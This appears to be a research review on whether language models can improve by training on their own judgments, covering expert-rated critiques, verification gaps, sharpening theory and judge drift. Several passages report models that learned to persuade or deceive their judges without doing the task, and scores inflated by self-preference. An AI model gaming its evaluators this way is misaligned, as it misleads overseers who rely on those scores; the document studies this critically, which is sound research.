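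The original dataset had 951 critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and other researchers also rated some. Rating a short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes. A model's error depends on how it orders critiques of the same text. If an expert rates two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model ranks the weaker one higher, the error is 0.7. If the expert's ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, the same mistake adds an error of only 0.02. A correct order adds no error, and a tie adds half the difference between the ratings. The final figure averages these errors over the pairs for each text and then over all the texts.

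*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 experiment, used these ratings to compare immediate and reasoned judgments:

| Model | Error of immediate ratings | Error of reasoned ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |

Reasoning reduced the error by 23% for Opus and 8% for Qwen. This was a small preliminary test without margins of error, so the difference for Qwen in particular could be due to chance. In the 2025 tests, turning on extended thinking lowered the error in six of ten pairs of models, raised it in three and left one unchanged. Most of the differences were small. But those models already wrote out some reasoning with extended thinking off, so the tests didn't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

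The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen to give the expert's rating immediately. Across five splits of the data, this closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus on critiques Qwen hadn't trained on. On one split, Qwen's error fell from 0.1106 to 0.0758 after three passes through the training data and to 0.0532 after twelve. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrases.

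This is good evidence that a fast judgment can capture much of what a slow one contains, but the slow judgments came from a person, not from Qwen's own reasoning. If Qwen had learned to match its own reasoned ratings exactly, its error would have fallen only from about 0.108 to 0.100. Opus has more to gain from its own reasoning, but the experiment didn't include training Opus.

Fine-tuning helped most with bad critiques written by models. Before training, Qwen rated 29% of the very weak critiques written by models 0.9 or higher, but only 10% of those written by people. After training, it rated none of them that high.

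This could be related to self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing, which would be especially damaging in a model that trains on its own scores. But this isn't a clean test of self-preference, since Qwen may not have written these critiques, and the researchers included some model-written critiques because model judges rated them highly.

### How independent the expert ratings are

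The expert ratings are only partly independent of AI models. People made them by hand, but Cooper rechecked the ratings where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This can correct her own mistakes, but it won't catch mistakes that she and the models share. Model judges also helped select which critiques went into the dataset.

A smaller test shows how much the ratings depend on one person. Four researchers each rated the same 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven to eight hours. Two more people rated some of the critiques. Participants were to change a rating only because of an argument, not just because others disagreed. Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings with access to the model judges' ratings but not the other people's. Her average distance from the group's eventual ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077.

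This is a rare case in which a second look at philosophical arguments seems to have helped. Cooper thought most of the benefit came from rechecking and little from the models' ratings. But her final ratings were part of the group average, and she may have persuaded the others during the discussion. Her later judgments better predicted what the group would agree on, but the group could still be wrong.

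### Whether reflection can be its own standard

One argument for training on later judgments is that reflection partly defines good judgment where no answer key exists. The target for Christiano's approval-directed agent, for example, is the rating that Hugh would give after thinking at length. If someone asks which career suits their values, it is hard to say what could make an answer right except that they would endorse it on reflection. Cooper and colleagues likewise use the average rating after discussion to approximate the truth. In one of their cases, raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, which suggests that discussion can do more than spread one person's opinions.

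The opposing argument is that a model can become more coherent and persuasive without becoming more accurate. The meta-judge came to prefer high scores almost every time, and Liu and colleagues' models learned to persuade judges without doing the task. Opus 4's assessment of the Aunt Dahlia critique was clear and orderly, but its rating was almost the opposite of the experts', and training on thousands of such assessments would make the model give the wrong rating faster.

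Someone who thinks that reflection sets the standard can reply that these models reflected badly, and that better reflection would have exposed the mistakes. That defence is reasonable, but if only good reflection counts, a model's later judgment isn't better by definition, and developers have to test whether it is. Cooper's second look also had an advantage that a model training on its own verdicts lacks, because the people who later discussed her ratings could bring up points she had missed.

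Later expert review could provide one such test. Experts would rate a set of arguments without seeing any model's ratings, and developers would keep that set out of training. If training a model on its own reasoned ratings brought its immediate ratings closer to the experts', that would support the method. The evidence would be stronger if the experts disagreed about the arguments' conclusions. If the model became more confident and its explanations convinced more readers, but its ratings came no closer to the experts', it would have become only more persuasive.

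Some conceptual subjects also contain questions with known answers. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine the argument ratings with two other tests. One checks whether a model's opinions are consistent, for instance whether it gives "A and B" a probability no higher than A alone. The other has 407 questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice, with answers that the research group Epoch AI describes as objectively correct. The test's creators keep these questions separate from 130 others about a model's attitudes.

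The consistency test alone can't settle the dispute, because a model that gives A a probability of 90% and "A and B" 80% passes it even if A is false. If training a model on its own judgments raised its consistency but not its accuracy on the decision theory questions, the training would have improved only its coherence. Claude Fable 5 already answers 98% of those questions correctly, so the strongest models have little room to improve on them, but a fall in accuracy would still show up.

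Researchers could test reflection on arguments by planting errors, as they do with descriptions of pictures. They could hide a false step in a sound critique and see whether the model lowers its rating more often after reasoning than before. This would test only the kinds of mistake they thought to plant.

Comparing models' judgments with expert ratings will become less informative as models improve. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 out of 100 on the argument test, because the ratings are noisy. In August 2026, they loosely predicted that models would start to approach that limit in about a year. Beyond that point, when a model and an expert disagree, either could be wrong, and finding out which would take more expert time per argument than the current ratings do.

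## What theory says about learning from one's own judgment

A model that trains only on its own answers learns no new facts about the world. Information theory makes this precise with the data processing inequality, which says that processing data can't increase what the data reveal about their source. Let X be the truth about some subject, Z the model before training and Z′ the model after training on nothing but its own output. Then

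I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about the other. Yet majority-vote training has made models much better at maths. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe this puzzle and the usual answer to it, which is that models have "hidden knowledge" that they can't easily put into their answers.

A Sudoku puzzle with one solution already determines every empty square, so solving it adds no information in the inequality's sense. But the solved grid is much more useful to someone who can't solve the puzzle. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard information theory misleads here because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For a limited observer, computation can create information worth learning. One of the paper's examples is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero,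 which learned to play at a superhuman level from simple rules and no human games.

A model can also improve by training on a selection of its own answers. If it is right half the time and can partly tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the answers it accepts will be right more than half the time.

### The generation-verification gap

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a model gains by selecting among its own answers. The paper defines the generation-verification gap as the accuracy of the answers after the model reweights them using its own checks, minus their accuracy before.

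Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and the same model, acting as judge, accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 40 right and 20 wrong, so two-thirds of the accepted answers are right, and the gap between accuracy after selection and accuracy before it is about 17 points. If it accepts 60% of both kinds, it keeps 30 of each and the gap is zero. In general, selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, which is 2 in the first case. If the model never gets a question right, those odds stay at zero and the judge can't help.

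Whether a second round helps depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If the mistakes are random, the odds of a correct answer double again with each round, and accuracy rises from 2/3 to 4/5 to 8/9. If the judge always accepts the same wrong answers, then once the model has learned to give only answers the judge accepts, the judge rejects nothing and accuracy stays at 2/3.

Song and colleagues state that for a model to improve, its answers must vary, its checks must be informative, and training must closely reproduce the selected answers. One round of training then raises accuracy by at least the gap in accuracy between the selected answers and the model's original ones, minus any accuracy lost in copying.

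They measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, sampling 128 answers to each question and checking each answer once. On maths, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly any way of checking. Among larger models that wrote out reasons before giving a score, the gap, taken as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew with the computing power used to build the model. Results for two other tasks were:

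| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

The trivia gaps are close to zero because a model needs the same fact to check an answer as to give it. A finished Sudoku grid is far easier to check than to produce, but only the largest model could check grids well enough to benefit. Selection nearly tripled its accuracy.

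When Song and colleagues repeated the process on school maths, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. A judge that makes consistent mistakes would produce roughly this result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, single answers improved, but a large batch of attempts became less likely to include a right answer. Song and colleagues suspect that the model failed to recognise rare right answers and settled on wrong ones.

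Combining checks whose mistakes differed helped. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three ways of checking gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used separately and 3.7 points when an answer had to pass all three.

### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues describe self-training as sharpening, which means moving probability onto the answers the model itself rates highest. In their main analysis, an answer's rating is the probability the original model assigns to the complete answer.

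A model doesn't always give its most probable answer, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose an answer starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Three continuations are equally likely after A, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20%. Only one continuation is possible after B, so that answer has a probability of 40% and is the most probable. A model that always picks the most likely next token will still start with A. Finding the most probable answer can take an impractical amount of computation, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy, so developers can sample many answers, keep the most probable one and train the model on it.

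This works only if the top answer turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure how well the model covers its top answers with a coverage coefficient, C, the average of 1/p over all questions, where p is the original model's probability of giving its top answer. If p is 10% on half the questions and 1% on the rest, C is (10 + 100)/2, or 55. A higher C means worse coverage. Fifty samples will almost always include an answer with a 10% probability, but will include one with a 1% probability only about 40% of the time.

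Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of samples that is enough for sharpening is

C × log M / (δε²)

Here M is the number of different models that training could produce, ε is the share of questions on which sharpening may fail, and δ is the probability that the sharpened model may still give to other answers on the remaining questions. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed. Huang and colleagues also prove that, if δ is held constant, any method that only samples and scores a fixed number of answers per question needs nearly as many samples in the worst case. A version that adjusts the number of answers to each question can beat this limit, and halving ε then only doubles the samples. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C, but only under further assumptions about the model.

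Besides good coverage, the result assumes that the trained model can reproduce the selected answers. This is a real restriction, because some reasoning needs a series of steps that training can't compress into an immediate answer, according to proofs that Huang and colleagues cite. Their own method compresses a choice among parallel attempts rather than a series of steps, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can learn to state immediately what it now reaches through a long trace.

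The theorem shows that training can reach the answer the model already favours, but experiments have to establish whether that answer is right. On the earlier probability question, a tempting wrong answer was more common than the right one, so sharpening towards the most common answer would make the model worse.

Huang and colleagues found that the most probable of 50 answers was more accurate than a single random sample for every combination of model and task, but more accurate than always picking the likeliest next token for only some. They then trained models on the selected answers for four promising combinations. Relative to always picking the likeliest next token, accuracy rose by 19% for Phi-3.5-Mini on competition maths, 12% on logic questions and 2% on school maths, and by 9% for Mistral-7B on competition maths. These results show that sharpening can work, but not how much it usually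 helps, because the researchers chose promising cases and reported the best version from each training run.

Choosing the most probable answer from a larger number of samples sometimes lowered accuracy. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer less than 0.003%. With GPT-3.5 on school maths, selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning. Sharpening can therefore make a model favour more probable answers while making it less accurate.

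### How the gains level off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model the whole course of training. They track the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, s, and about the answers it selects after checking, v. Lower uncertainty stands for greater ability. In the simplest version, both fall at a rate proportional to the gap between them:

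ds/dt = −αk(s − v)

dv/dt = −βk(s − v)

The constants α and β set how fast each one improves, and k sets the overall speed. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so ordinary answers catch up with selected ones and the gap shrinks exponentially:

s − v = (s₀ − v₀)e^(−k(α − β)t)

where s₀ and v₀ are the starting values. Suppose s starts at 100 and v at 80, and α is twice β. Then s falls by 40 while v falls by 20, and they meet at 60, where improvement stops. If v had started at 70, they would have met at 40. A model whose checks start out further ahead of its answers can improve more.

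Over ten passes through the training data, the fitted curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Its accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition maths and from 73.4% to 88.5% on school maths. But these results come from the questions the model trained on, and many other formulas would fit a curve that falls and flattens. Also, the selection rule picks the least uncertain of the answers that pass the check, which by itself tends to put v below s.

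Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Compared with self-training alone, this raised competition maths scores by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On school maths, it raised Phi-4-mini's score by 0.1 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8. Llama had already reached 88.7% there on its own, and DeepSeek-V3 scored only 91.2%, so Llama could learn little from its answers.

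The equations can't describe a model that improves and then gets worse, because they assume both quantities keep improving until they level off. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a system in which one model writes questions and another learns from its own most common answers. Over 15 rounds, accuracy on separate test questions peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. The gap's disappearance would explain why gains stop, but the decline needs another cause, such as a loss of variety or answers that exploit the scoring.

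Wang and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They fit a small language model to one round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's are to predict. In this run the difference reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked, while four common measures, such as the variety of the answers, gave no clear warning. But the new measure detects only novelty, so a round full of new mistakes would also score high.

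### Judges that change and answers that exploit them

In the first example, selection raised accuracy from 50% to 67%. Suppose that training also taught the model to write more convincing mistakes, so that the judge now accepts 80% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. Another round of selection lowers accuracy from 67% to 64%. The gap is now negative, and measuring it before training could not have predicted this.

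Song and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they had models compare answers in a knockout tournament. Each round generally gained less than the one before, because more and more of the surviving wrong answers were ones the judge misjudged. The small Llama that learned to deceive other models when they judged its answers is a much more serious case. Sharpening theory doesn't cover such changes in the judge, because in the theory all ratings come from the original model. Having a fixed judge may be one reason majority-vote training was steadier when the votes came from the original model.

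Judges can also drift when they learn from their own verdicts. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, describe a judge that inferred what a user wanted and decided whether an answer complied. They trained it repeatedly on its own output and tested it on the same set of answers each time. It accepted fewer answers every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although each criticism seemed reasonable by itself. They give no figures. By contrast, the scores of the self-rewarding model with a meta-judge drifted upwards. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when a system can revise its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only the change in criteria.

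Checking every update also has limits. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if the proposed programs can run without limit and refer to themselves, no check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Time limits and a finite list of proposals make such a check possible, but it guarantees improvement only on the measured score, so it will approve persuasive mistakes if they raise that score.

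### Whether selection must come from outside

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that lasting improvement needs a standard from outside the model. They say a language model learns patterns in text rather than what is true, so it has no criterion of its own for good training data. They think adding a second model as a checker doesn't solve this, because the two tend to start cooperating tacitly. They want selection to depend on the real consequences of what the model does, and to be hard for the model to manipulate.

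Li and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. If an outside signal S helps to choose the training data, the limit becomes

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

The last term is what the signal reveals about the truth beyond what the model already contains. Without a signal, this term is zero, and the model's information about the truth can only stay the same or shrink. The signal can come from sources other than people. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) counts failed experiments, sensor readings and theorem checkers among these sources, and points out that a large body of human text may add little if it repeats what the model already represents.

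The inequality does not prove this conclusion, because it limits information rather than accuracy. A model that answered every yes-or-no question wrong would have all the information needed to answer them correctly, but someone would have to tell it to reverse its answers. Even a little outside evidence can therefore make much of a model's existing knowledge usable.

Li and colleagues also count a frozen judge as an outside signal. A frozen copy of the original model can prevent drift and restore what later versions have lost, but it contains nothing that the original didn't. A proof checker is harder for the theory to explain. A proof's validity follows from rules the model may already have learned, so an observer with unlimited computing power would learn nothing new from the checker. The checker is still useful because it applies the rules reliably and doesn't share the model's mistakes.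 The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the argument from information does, which is that the check should make different mistakes from the model and that training the model shouldn't change the check.

The best reply to the case for outside selection is that the outside evidence has already gone in. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, point out that a model has learned from an enormous amount of text before self-training begins. They argue that several successful methods work by making the model's answers cohere, meaning that each answer is likely given all the others. For answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, coherence is

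log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ | a₁) + log p(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

A model might say that 91 is prime when asked only that. If its other answers include 7 × 13 = 91, it becomes far more likely to answer "not prime". Here, the consistent set of answers is also the correct one. One algorithm picks a question, samples a new answer given the model's current answers to all the others, and repeats.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that prefer simpler sets of answers, the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring simplicity with the model that best approximates the source of the true answers. They argue that in practice this is a model trained on as much text as possible, and they cite experiments in which such methods matched training on correct labels. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) guarantees steady improvement for one coherence-based method but finds that another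 natural version can't improve models in general.

This reply shows that a model can improve during self-training without new evidence, but whether it does depends on what it learned earlier. If most of the text on a subject repeats the same misconception, the most coherent set of answers may include it. Qiu and colleagues compare their method to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the result of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they agree. Philosophers still debate when different people who do this would reach the same views. Similarly, a model that made its moral opinions fully coherent could settle on one of several consistent positions, and coherence alone would give no reason to prefer that one.
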